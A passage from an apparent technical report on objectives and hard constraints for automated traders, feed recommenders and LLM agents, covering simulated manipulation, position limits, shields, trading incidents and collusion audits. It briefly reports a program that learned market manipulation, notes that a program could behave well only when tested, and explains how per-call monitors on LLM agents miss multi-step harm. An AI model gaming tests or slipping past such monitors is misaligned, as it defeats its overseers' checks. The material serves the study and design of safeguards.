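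Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that such rankings need not conflict with a business built on engagement. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, puts more emphasis on the fall in use on two of the three platforms, and quotes Stray as saying that the team doesn't know why X was different. Both readings fit the changes in use, which were all less than half a minute a day.

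The alternative rankings slightly worsened participants' reported experiences on the platforms and had no effect on their well-being or knowledge of the news. A target built to reduce polarisation can neglect whether people enjoy the service, just as an engagement target can neglect polarisation. The results cover only desktop browsers and people who kept the extension for at least a week, so a platform that changed its mobile app might see quite different effects.

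### Programs that discover manipulation

Profit targets leave out the law, so a program that pursues one can arrive at illegal trades. Mizuta's *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) describes a program that searched for the best investment strategy in a simulated market with 900 other traders. It used a genetic algorithm, which tests many candidate strategies, keeps the best and recombines them to make new ones. After 15 million simulated runs, the program arrived at trades that amplified the market's price movements. Mizuta classed them as market manipulation, although nobody had told the program to do so.

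Mizuta then repeated the search as a backtest, in which a program trades against recorded prices that its orders cannot change. This time the search did not discover manipulation as a strategy. An invented example shows why. A program buys ten shares at an average of £105, which pushes the price from £100 to £110. Other traders follow the trend and carry the price to £120. The program then sells its shares at an average of £115 and makes £100. In a backtest where the recorded price stayed at £100, the same trades would earn nothing, because the purchases could not raise the price or draw in other traders.

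A firm that trains its program only on past prices prevents it from learning to profit by moving them, but the program will also underestimate what its own orders cost. A more realistic simulator, in which orders move prices, corrects that error but also lets the program learn manipulation. Mizuta's result is good evidence that a profit target gives a program no reason to avoid manipulation. It is much weaker evidence of how often real programs would learn to manipulate, since they can't practise 15 million times on a real market and real traders may not follow the trend as readily as simulated ones.

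Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman have studied the manipulation of benchmarks, which are published prices that determine what one party to a contract owes the other. Suppose a firm holds contracts that pay it £1,000 for every penny of a benchmark calculated from the day's share trades. Its program buys shares at inflated prices, which loses £2,000 but raises the benchmark by five pence. The contracts pay an extra £5,000, so the firm gains £3,000 overall, and whoever is on the other side of the contracts loses £5,000.

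A modeller who saw only the share trades would conclude that the program was incompetent. If the model gave the simulated program the objective of making money on shares, it would never place those orders. The modelled objective has to include what the firm owns outside the simulated market, which outsiders usually don't know.

### What "maximises engagement" leaves out

The modelled objective can also omit things that the real system takes into account. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that Netflix ranks titles using signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings as proxies for whether members will keep subscribing. An extra hour of viewing earns nothing directly from a subscriber on a flat fee, but it does earn money for a platform that sells advertising. A model that represents both companies as maximising engagement would leave out this difference.

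If other rankings could increase the time that Stray and colleagues' participants spent on X, X's own ranking was not maximising time on the site, at least for desktop users. This is consistent with X's published formula. A model that assumed X maximised viewing time would have used the wrong feed as its baseline.

Several other influences also shape what a real platform shows, and each belongs in a different part of the model.

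| Influence | How to include it |
|---|---|
| Advertisers | A lower score for posts they don't want to appear beside |
| Law | Removal of illegal posts before ranking |
| Content rules | Removal, or a lower score for borderline posts |
| Survey answers and "not interested" buttons | Extra terms in the score, based on the few users who respond |
| The platform's owner and staff | Changes to the weights during the scenario |

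These influences vary in size. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe what users say they want, so engagement remains the main target and the survey term may be small. The owner's influence could be large, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that their results depend on it.

A model that leaves out the law and the content rules tends to produce a worse feed than the real one, which can make a proposed reform look more effective than it would be. For example, if the simulated platform shows 100 illegal posts that the real platform would already have removed, a new filter will appear to remove 100 posts but would remove none in practice.

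## How hard constraints are written down

A ban on illegal posts has to stay outside a feed's score. If it were just another term in the sum, an illegal post with enough replies could still score high enough to be shown, and the constraint would no longer be hard. Several other common ways of writing a limit have the same weakness.

In the table, s is the situation an actor is in, a is its action and t is the time step.

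| Form | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action removed from the options | aₜ ∈ A(sₜ) | A trader with no shares has no "sell" option |
| Condition on every state | position(sₜ) ≤ 100 for every t | A trader never holds more than 100 contracts |
| Rule about sequences | G(hidden → G ¬shown) | Once a user hides a post, the feed never shows it to them again |
| Cap on an average | E[cost] ≤ d | A feed shows at most two borderline posts per visit on average |
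| Penalty | maximise reward − λ × cost | A program loses £10 of reward for each contract above 100 |
| Norm with a sanction | pre → [a] viol | A trader who posts orders it plans to cancel commits a violation and may have to pay a fine |

In the sequence rule, G means "at every step from now on" and ¬ means "not". The norm means that, under the conditions "pre", action a leads to a state the designer has labelled a violation. Removed actions, conditions on states and sequence rules are hard constraints if something enforces them. An actor can usually still exceed a limit written as an average, a penalty or a norm.

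An actor may have to give up a lot to guarantee a condition on states, because it chooses only its own actions. One such condition is the portfolio insurer's promise that assets will never fall below £80 million. If shares could lose all their value between two checks, the fund could keep the promise only by holding £80 million in cash, which leaves £20 million for shares. With its multiplier of 3, it holds £60 million in shares. A hard floor would therefore cost the client two-thirds of any initial gain.

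Bench-Capon's *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms* discusses two trains whose circular tracks share a tunnel. The aim is to avoid a state, both trains being in the tunnel at once, but the rule forbids an action: the eastbound train may not enter unless the westbound train is well away. The rule also forbids many entries that would have been harmless, because each train acts without information about the other's next move.

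A rule about a sequence of events can be checked only if the model's state records the earlier events. For example, if a recommender must never show a post that the user has hidden, today's posts aren't enough to check the rule, so the modeller has to add a list of hidden posts to the state. The rule then becomes an ordinary condition that no post on the list appears.

### Why a cap on an average is not a hard limit

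Suppose a trader has to keep its average position across runs to 100 or less. In ten runs of a scenario, it holds 50 in nine and 400 in the tenth. The average is (9 × 50 + 400) / 10 = 85, so the trader has complied, although it held four times the limit in one run. If a position of 300 is enough to bankrupt the firm, the firm fails in one of the ten runs.

Averages matter here because the standard framework for limiting a learning program is built on them. A Markov decision process lists the possible situations and actions, the reward for each action, and the probability of each next situation, which depends only on the current situation and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a cap, d:

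maximise E[sum of γᵗ × reward] subject to E[sum of γᵗ × cost] ≤ d

E is the average over all the ways a run could go, and γ is the discount factor. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the constraint and counts this one among the most popular. Its cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so algorithms can handle the two together. Discounting weakens the cap further. If γ is 0.9, a breach at step 20 counts 12% as much as one at the start, so a program can meet the cap by breaking the limit later.

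Other versions of the constraint treat the same trader differently.

| Limit | Notation | Result for the trader |
|---|---|---|
| Average position of at most 100 | E[x] ≤ 100 | Met, with an average of 85 |
| At most a 10% chance of exceeding 100 | P(x > 100) ≤ 0.1 | Met exactly |
| Never more than 100 | P(x ≤ 100) = 1 | Broken in the tenth run |
| No breaches on average | E[number of breaches] ≤ 0 | Broken, with an average of 0.1 |

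The last row uses a conversion described in *FISAR* (2020). It replaces the size of the position with a count of breaches and sets the cap to zero. A count can't be negative, so a good run can't offset a bad one, and the average is zero only if every run has no breaches. A modeller can therefore write a hard limit within the standard framework, but only with this count and a cap of zero.

A limit on the chance of a breach is also different from a limit on the average number of breaches. Suppose that in one run out of ten the trader exceeds 100 on five days. The chance of any breach is 10%, but the average number of breaches is 0.5. The average is never lower than the chance, so capping the average at 0.1 guarantees a chance of 10% or less, but it also rules out this trader, who meets the 10% limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*,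 point out that many safety requirements for robots concern the chance of a collision during a whole task. Their training method can limit that chance directly, and they used it to train a small drone to fly between waypoints.

Some limits apply to a total within each run, such as a ban on selling more than £10 million in a day. A program can enforce such a limit one order at a time by tracking how much remains. After it has sold £7 million, the limit on its next order is £3 million.

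### When a penalty stops working

A penalty lets a program exceed its limit when the expected profit is larger than the penalty. The program that loses £10 for each contract above 100 stops at 100 if an extra contract brings an expected profit of £8. If the expected profit rises to £12, each extra contract is worth £2 after the penalty, and the program buys as many as it can. It does this on the days when the market seems to offer the most, which may well be when a large position is most dangerous.

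X's formula treats user reports the same way. Under the August 2026 weights, a 4.7-percentage-point increase in a post's chance of a reply offsets a 0.1% chance of a report.

Penalties are common in machine learning partly because a program can use them to meet a cap on an average. The training procedure raises λ when the average is above the cap and lowers it when the average is below. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes choosing and adjusting λ as the main difficulty, and notes that the method doesn't ensure safety while the program is learning. Even a perfectly chosen λ only keeps the average within the cap, and the trader with 400 contracts would meet that condition.

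A penalty works as a hard limit if it is larger than anything the program could gain by breaking the limit. The designer of a game with a maximum score can calculate such a penalty. In a market, nobody knows the largest possible gain, and a program that badly overestimates a share's value may also overestimate what it would gain by breaking the limit. A huge penalty could also make a Q-learner avoid safe actions, much as rare failures drove simulated investors out of healthy funds. Removing the forbidden action from the program's options avoids both problems.

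### Preventing violations or punishing them

Researchers who build systems of interacting programs have argued since the early 1990s about whether to prevent violations or punish them. In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot (1995) used the library rules at Imperial College to argue that designers need a logic of obligation whenever they have to distinguish what ought to happen from what does happen. A borrower ought to return a book on time, but a model of the library has to allow for late books.

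In computing, by contrast, "forbidden" usually means that something will not happen (Logrippo, 2007, *Normative Systems*). A firewall that forbids traffic from a website drops that traffic. In another of Logrippo's examples, a hospital that doesn't want its accounts department to read patients' health histories can either have its software block the request or penalise staff who look.

The field calls the first approach regimentation and the second enforcement. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre define both as changes to a game tree, in which each branch is an action. Regimentation removes the branches that lead to violations. Perfect enforcement keeps every branch but changes the payoffs, so that at least one lawful outcome has a higher payoff for the actor than any violation.

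Suppose a trader can earn £50,000 by spoofing or £20,000 by trading honestly. If the regulator catches every spoofer, a fine of more than £30,000 makes honesty more profitable. If it catches only one in ten, the fine has to exceed £300,000 to have the same effect on a trader who cares only about average profit. But Grossi and colleagues note that an actor who already faces a very high punishment has little reason to avoid further violations.

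A person or program also has to impose the fine, and needs a reason to do so. Grossi and colleagues show that this creates new norms for the enforcers, which need enforcing in turn, and that the chain ends only when enforcement at some level is automatic. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) has the actors watch one another and earn tokens for detecting violations. This can eliminate accidental violations. No stable arrangement eliminates deliberate ones completely, but the designer can make them as rare as desired. Intuitively, if nobody ever broke the rule, watching would earn nothing, so actors would stop watching and breaking the rule would become profitable again.

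Regimentation makes a system more predictable, and it also works on actors who don't respond to incentives, such as someone who makes a typing error that no fine could deter. The case for enforcement is that people who write rules make mistakes and can't foresee every situation. Bench-Capon notes that if the westbound train breaks down in the tunnel, the only way to rescue its passengers may be for the other train to enter slowly. A firm that needs to sell shares to pay its debts could face a similar problem if its software blocked large sales. Some rules also can't be regimented. For example, a library can't make it impossible to keep a book too long.

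Grossi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the system permits an action, checks the result, and undoes the action if the result breaks a rule. If a rule forbids throwing a six, the player can throw the die and take back any six, instead of never throwing. Exchanges do something similar when they cancel trades made at obviously mistaken prices. In a fast market, though, other traders may have reacted to those prices before the exchange cancels the trades.

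A scenario should enforce a constraint the same way the real system does. If the model makes spoofing impossible when real regulators only punish it, the scenario will contain no spoofing, and nobody can use it to find out what level of fine would deter spoofing.

### Limits on feeds

Content rules combine both methods. Once moderators have removed a post, the recommender can't show it, however high its score. But the post may have been in the feed for hours by then. At 1,000 views an hour, a post removed after six hours could reach 6,000 people. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform isn't liable for an illegal post it doesn't know about, but it can become liable if it learns of the post and doesn't remove it quickly. A simulated feed that never contains an illegal post is therefore stricter than the law requires.

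The same Act makes the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict such things as a person's interests or behaviour. As a constraint on the decision procedure, the rule says

score(post, user's profile) = score(post)

This restricts what the recommender can use, but not what it can show. A platform could comply by offering a feed in date order, or one that ranks posts by total replies. The posts in the second feed might be just as angry as those in the personalised feed. Users also have to choose the option. The modeller should therefore apply the restriction only to users who switch, and shouldn't assume that it makes their feeds calmer. For the platform, the rule is a norm with a sanction, since the Act allows fines of up to 6% of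 worldwide annual turnover.

### Limits on orders

Trading firms rely more on prevention because a program can do a lot of damage before any penalty is applied. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them and block any that exceed a client's credit limit or appear to have the wrong price or size. MiFID II (the EU's main law on financial markets) and its technical standards require similar pre-trade controls. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, lists five of them. The table adds position limits and kill switches.

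| Control | What it does | Form of constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders priced too far from the market | Removed action |
| Maximum order value | Blocks orders worth too much money | Removed action |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for too many shares or contracts | Removed action |
| Message limit | Caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a firm sends | Sequence rule |
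| Execution throttle | Stops a strategy that has run automatically too many times | Sequence rule |
| Position limit | Caps how much a trader can hold | Condition on every state |
| Kill switch | Cancels waiting orders and sends no more until someone restarts the system | Sequence rule |

Position limits can have exceptions. Under MiFID II, for example, the limits on some commodity contracts do not apply to positions that a non-financial firm holds to reduce its business risks.

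In its non-binding briefing, ESMA doesn't consider a block hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends adding soft ones at lower thresholds. It also suggests that dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order.

Traders must not get around a hard block by slicing an order into smaller pieces. A £10 million limit would block a £100 million order but allow 20 separate orders of £5 million. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order, each slice and the running total.

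A limit on the size of each order can work exactly as written without capping the total, as happened at Citigroup in May 2018. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank, which required Citigroup to enter matching buy and sell orders. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff noticed only the rejected buy order, split it in two and resubmitted it. The first part bought 2 million shares in the closing auction with no price limit and no matching sale. The price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

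Even ESMA's hard blocks bind only the trader, because the firm chooses the thresholds and must have a written procedure for sending a blocked order anyway. The modeller can treat these blocks as absolute in a scenario that lasts a minute, but should let the firm change them in one that lasts a day, after a delay to involve risk and compliance staff, as ESMA wants.

These controls apply to an order regardless of what produced it. A maximum order value limits a random trader and an LLM agent in the same way, so a modeller can represent the control without specifying how either decides. The right threshold may still depend on the trader, and ESMA asks firms to consider the risks of signals from reinforcement learning and generative AI when they design their controls.

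### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

ESMA's briefing came from a review that followed a flash crash in the Nordic markets on 2 May 2022. That morning, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, but typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). The order system treated this as 58 million units of a share index priced at about $7,684 each, and created 349 orders worth $444 billion.

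The trader did check the basket's value, but the price feed for that part of the screen wasn't working. The system used a price of −1 instead, so the screen showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading them all. A final box showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

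| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked outright by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed after the trader dismissed the soft warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| – of these, rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| – of these, suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| – of these, never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest at 09:10, about 14 minutes after sending the basket. The selling program was spreading its orders over the whole day, which probably prevented a much larger sale. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

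The missing limit was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, with a threshold of $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that such a block in London would have cancelled every order. London had only a soft limit of $100 million on the total, and its warning that morning was that the system couldn't find the basket's value because market data was missing.

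The hard limits that existed applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. With 349 stocks, the value limit would have allowed a basket of up to $698 billion. If the $444 billion had been spread evenly, each order would have been worth about $1.3 billion, below that limit. The average order in the basket the trader meant to create was about $166,000, so the $2 billion limit was about 12,000 times the size of a typical order and too high to catch an ordinary mistake.

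Another hard block could have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup blocked orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume if they bypassed its trading algorithms, but it had no such block for orders like these. A different control, which suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by 15%, suspended only eight of the orders. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and hadn't reviewed it since.

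Within two weeks Citigroup had extended the daily-volume block to these orders, cut the limit per stock to $250 million, returned the price threshold to 5% and added a hard limit of $4 billion on the whole basket. The basket limit is still high for a trader who wants to sell $58 million. An order 68 times too large would total $3.9 billion, which is under the limit, so only the other controls could stop such an order.

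## How hard constraints are checked

Citigroup's limits worked as written but still let through about $189 billion of mistaken orders. Ten years earlier, Knight Capital, an American broker, had a limit low enough to prevent a disaster but had never connected it to the software that sent its orders.

Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on an account for trades that its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account began to fill on the morning of 1 August 2012, and within 45 minutes Knight had about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

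Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and stopped once the customer's order was filled. An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, lost this stopping rule in 2005, when Knight moved the code that counted the shares and didn't retest the feature. The fault did no harm for years because Knight no longer used Power Peg. In July 2012, a technician installed new software that reused the setting that turned on Power Peg, but missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August, that setting started Power Peg on the missed server, which sent millions of orders while handling 212 small customer orders.

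Checking a constraint means finding out whether the written rule matches what was intended, whether the system obeys it, and whether the version in a scenario model matches the one in the deployed system. Citigroup's written rule did not match what was intended, and Knight's system did not obey its rule. A modeller who copied the $2 million limit from Knight's records would have failed the third check, because the simulated firm would have stopped at $2 million and the real one did not.

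There are four main ways of checking, and each could have helped Knight.

| Method | What it covers | What Knight would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every possible input to a described system | A description that included the old code on the eighth server |
| Testing | The cases tried | A test of Power Peg after the change in 2005 |
| Runtime monitor | The action the system is about to take | A running comparison of the shares customers ordered with the shares the router sent for |
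| Audit of records | What has already happened | A wider review after a $7.5 million trading error in October 2011 |

The monitor would have been the most direct remedy, but it has to count outstanding orders as well as completed trades. Suppose a customer orders 500 shares, the router has bought 400, and two more orders for 100 each are waiting at exchanges. If the monitor counts only completed trades, each waiting order appears to stay within the 500-share limit, but if both are filled, the customer ends up with 600 shares. Knight's position limits for its trading groups also ignored outstanding orders.

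Knight relied on people watching a screen that showed positions after the trades had happened, didn't show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account filling at the open but couldn't quickly tell why. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

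### Proving that an auction keeps to its rules

Exchanges are good candidates for formal proof because their matching rules are short and public, and because exchanges sometimes break them. *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019) cites SEC charges against the New York Stock Exchange for repeatedly failing to operate by its own rules.

Many exchanges open the day's trading with a call auction, in which they collect orders for a fixed period and then match them all at one price. In *Double Auctions*, Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024) proved that their matching program for these auctions has four properties. They wrote the proofs, which needed about 450 lemmas and theorems, in Coq, a program that checks every logical step.

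| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Limits respected | No buyer pays more than its bid and no seller receives less than its ask |
| Single price | Every trade takes place at the same price |
| Fairness | An order trades only if every better-priced order on its side, and every earlier one at the same price, has traded in full |
| Largest volume | No other set of single-price trades would exchange more shares |

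The proof of the first property is short enough to do by hand. The program sorts the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest. It pairs the first bid with the first ask, and so on down the lists, until it reaches a bid lower than the ask opposite it. Everyone in the pairs before that one trades at the ask from the last of those pairs.

If the bids are 105, 102, 99 and 95 and the asks are 90, 96, 98 and 101, each for one share, the first three pairs succeed and the fourth fails because 95 is less than 101. The price is therefore 98.

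For the general case, call the last successful pair b\* and a\*, so that the price is a\*. Every buyer who trades is at or above b\* in the sorted list, and b\* is at least a\* because that pair succeeded. Every seller who trades asked for a\* or less. So

buyer's bid ≥ b\* ≥ a\* = price

seller's ask ≤ a\* = price

and nobody trades at a price worse than its limit. The argument doesn't depend on the particular prices or the number of orders, so it covers every set of orders the exchange could receive. An order for several shares behaves like several orders for one.

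The argument depends on the sorting. If a faulty program took two bids in the order 95, 105 and paired them with asks of 90 and 98, both pairs would trade at 98, and the first buyer would pay 3 more than its limit. A test would miss this fault if the bids happened to arrive in the right order.

The property also guarantees less than an exchange's customers would want. A program that never matched anybody would respect every limit, which is one reason to prove as well that a program trades the largest possible volume. Whoever writes that rule has to choose whether all the trades must happen at a single price. With bids of 100 and 70 and asks of 60 and 90, an exchange can trade two shares by pairing 100 with 90 and 70 with 60, but no single price would suit both pairs. Garg and colleagues verified a second program for auctions that give up the single price to trade as many shares as possible.

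### Checking a real exchange against the proof

A proof that one program is correct does not show that the program an exchange runs is correct. Garg and colleagues addressed this by proving that any two results with the required properties give each order the same total number of shares, even if they pair buyers and sellers differently. If one result gave some bid more shares, it would have to give another bid fewer. In one of the two results, a less competitive bid would then have traded before a more competitive one was completely filled, which breaks the fairness rule. A regulator can therefore check an exchange's results without seeing its code, by running the verified program on the same orders and comparing the totals.

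Garg and colleagues ran the checker on one day's opening auctions for the 100 largest stocks at a prominent exchange. It reported violations in three auctions. In each, the exchange had left an order to sell at any price unmatched, although it had matched similar orders to buy. The raw data also contained an update to each of the three orders, which set a limit equal to the auction price and was timed to the same microsecond as the auction. A trader could hardly have sent such an update, so they suspect that the exchange's own system sent it. When they left out the orders to sell at any price, the violations disappeared.

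This result is useful, but it doesn't show that the exchange broke its rules. The checker found that the orders, the trades and the written rule were inconsistent, and people had to work out why. The exchange may have been following a rule that Garg and colleagues didn't know about. Most exchanges match orders continuously for the rest of the trading day, and *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (2024) provides a verified program fast enough to monitor an exchange during that time.

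Garg and colleagues trace this line of work to Passmore and Ignatovich, who argued in 2017 for formally verifying financial algorithms and then developed Imandra, a system that proves or refutes properties of such algorithms. Imandra's documentation, which *Imandra CodeLogician* (2026) cites, includes an example based on pricing at the SIX Swiss Exchange.

Attempting a proof can also expose a fault in the rule itself. Suppose a trading venue ranks bids by price, except that when two bids are less than 2p apart, the larger one goes first. It receives bids for 300 shares at £10.00, 200 at £10.01 and 100 at £10.02. The first must go ahead of the second, and the second ahead of the third, because they are larger. But the third must go ahead of the first, because its price is 2p higher. Each half of the rule sounds reasonable, but no ordering of these three bids satisfies both, so no program could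 follow the rule.

### What a test leaves open

Most firms check their programs with tests rather than proofs. If 3,000 randomly chosen orders pass a test, a firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about one order in 1,000 would fail. At a million orders a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 failures daily. The estimate also assumes that future orders will resemble the tested ones, which they won't during a market crash.

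*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) adds that a regulator can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a pricing program might receive. A firm could also build a program that behaves well only when it is being tested, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. Inspecting the code is expensive, may reveal trade secrets, and explains little if the program is a neural network.

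### Shields for learning programs

A program that learns by trial and error will try forbidden actions unless something stops it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a runtime monitor for such programs, called a shield. The shield can either give the program a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a common type of shield for programs that choose at random among their actions. The shield sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others in proportion so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a trading program would buy with a probability of 50%, hold with 30% and sell with 20%. If buying is forbidden, it holds with a probability of 0.3/0.5 = 60% and sells with a probability of 0.2/0.5 = 40%. If every action is forbidden, the shield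 uses a default.

A good shield also blocks actions that break no rule yet but make a later breach unavoidable. Suppose a trader must hold nothing at the close and can sell at most ten contracts a minute. With five minutes left, a position of 60 is still legal, but the trader can no longer clear it in time. The shield must therefore keep the position at or below ten times the number of minutes left. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) treats a situation as safe only if the program can stay within the rule whatever its environment does.

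So the shield needs a model of the environment, and its guarantee is only as good as that model. If buyers become scarce and the trader can sell only five contracts a minute, a position of 50 that the shield allowed will leave 25 unsold at the close. The portfolio insurer's formula has the same weakness. The insurer holds three times the cushion in shares, which is the most a shield would allow if it assumed that shares never fall by more than a third between checks.

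The shield in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) calculates each action's probability of leading to a violation and blocks any that are too risky compared with the safest action available. When every action is dangerous, it still permits the least dangerous one, so it doesn't enforce a hard constraint in the strict sense.

Calculating all this in advance quickly becomes impractical. A trader who can hold between 0 and 100 units of each of ten stocks has about 10²⁰ possible portfolios, even before prices are included. The 2020 method reduces the work by assessing only the decisions that could come next. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the whole process, from building the model to masking the unsafe actions, but demonstrates it in small grid worlds where an agent must avoid lava or an opponent. A market is much larger, and its transition probabilities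 are unknown.

### Enforcing rules on LLM agents

Developers now put similar monitors around LLM agents, which act by calling software tools. Most of these defences check only the call the agent is about to make, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). A typical rule blocks payments above a set amount.

Such a rule can miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might read an email with new bank details for a supplier, update the supplier's record, and pay the next invoice. Each call is routine, but if a fraudster sent the email, the payment goes to the fraudster. To prevent this, a monitor has to record where the bank details came from. AGENT-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), enforces rules about the order of tool calls while the model is still generating them. If one agent updates the record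 and another makes the payment, the monitor also has to track the information as it passes between them. FORGE, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), was built for this case.

Somebody still has to turn a written policy into conditions a program can check. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) splits each clause into three parts and gives each its own monitor. One part covers which items contain which others, and this can change while the agent is working. For example, if a policy bars an agent from sharing anything in a restricted folder, moving a subfolder into that folder extends the ban to every file in the subfolder.

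The evidence that these monitors help is mixed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed checks before an agent acts can improve both its compliance and its task completion rate, because some forbidden actions would have irreversibly ruined the task. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its own checks. Both results can be right, because a check makes little difference to an agent that rarely attempts the forbidden action. The second paper adds that developers usually present an enforcement system together with their own benchmark, which makes the systems hard to compare.

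An agent can also obey every rule and still do the wrong thing. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that edits code before establishing that the code needs changing. Similarly, a trading agent could stay within its limits but sell because it misread a headline.

### The regret test for pricing programs

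A monitor cannot block collusion by checking each price separately, because the same price can be collusive in one market and competitive in another. Hartline, Long and Zhang therefore propose auditing a seller's records for signs that it passed up profitable price cuts. Colluding sellers must forgo such cuts to keep prices high, but a competing seller has no reason to.

They measure this with calibrated regret. For each price p that the seller charged, the auditor finds the price q that would have earned the most in the same rounds, and adds up the missed profit:

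regret = Σₚ max over q of (1/T) Σ [(q − c) × x(q) − (p − c) × x(p)]

Here c is the seller's cost, x is the quantity it sells at each price, T is the number of rounds, and the inner sum covers the rounds in which the seller charged p. As a competitive program learns, its regret should approach zero.

For example, suppose a hotel's costs are £20 a room. On weekdays it charges £100, as its rival does, and fills 50 rooms. At £90 it would fill 60. At weekends it charges £60 and fills 40 rooms, but would fill only five at £90.

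| Prices | Profit per weekday | Profit per weekend day | Profit per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 on weekdays, £60 at weekends (actual) | £4,000 | £1,600 | £23,200 |
| £90 every day | £4,200 | £350 | £21,700 |
| £90 on weekdays, £60 at weekends | £4,200 | £1,600 | £24,200 |

The hotel's regret is £1,000 a week, or about £143 a day. A weaker and more common test compares the seller only with the best single price. The hotel would pass that test because varying its price earns more than charging £90 every day, so the test would not detect the missed price cut on weekdays. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that programs which pass the weaker test can sustain arbitrarily high prices, although the two it simulated settled on competitive prices.

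The auditor can't see how many rooms the hotel would have filled at prices it didn't charge. In the 2024 version of the test, the program therefore has to try every price occasionally and record the probability of choosing each one. If it charges £90 on 1% of days, each sale at £90 counts 100 times in the estimate. The hotel passes if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is no more than twice the regulator's threshold.

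The margin can be very large. With ten possible prices, each tried at least 1% of the time, and a threshold of 5% of the highest price, the formula requires about 6.8 billion rounds to guarantee a 95% chance of the right verdict. At one price a second, that would take more than 200 years. Fewer rounds would probably be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case, but the test clearly suits busy online markets better than hotels.

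### False alarms and missed collusion

An audit that requires sellers to try every price would fail competitive firms that never charge certain prices, such as firms whose prices always end in 99p. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much as at the nearest lower price it tried. This is the most it could have sold, because demand doesn't rise with price.

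That reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose a competitive hotel charges £90 on weekdays and has never tried £95. At £95 it would fill 54 rooms and make a profit of £4,050, but the auditor assumes it would fill 60 rooms and make £4,500. The auditor therefore calculates a regret of £300 a day that doesn't exist. The hotel can prove this wrong only by occasionally charging £95.

Bad pricing also looks like collusion. If the hotel charged £60 on weekdays and filled 80 rooms, it would earn £3,200 instead of £4,200. Its weekday regret would be £1,000, five times that of the hotel that kept its price at £100, even though its guests would pay less. Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept that programs that optimise poorly will fail the audit, and argue that a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use one. That argument may justify banning such programs, but a regulator would need more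 than a failed audit to prove collusion.

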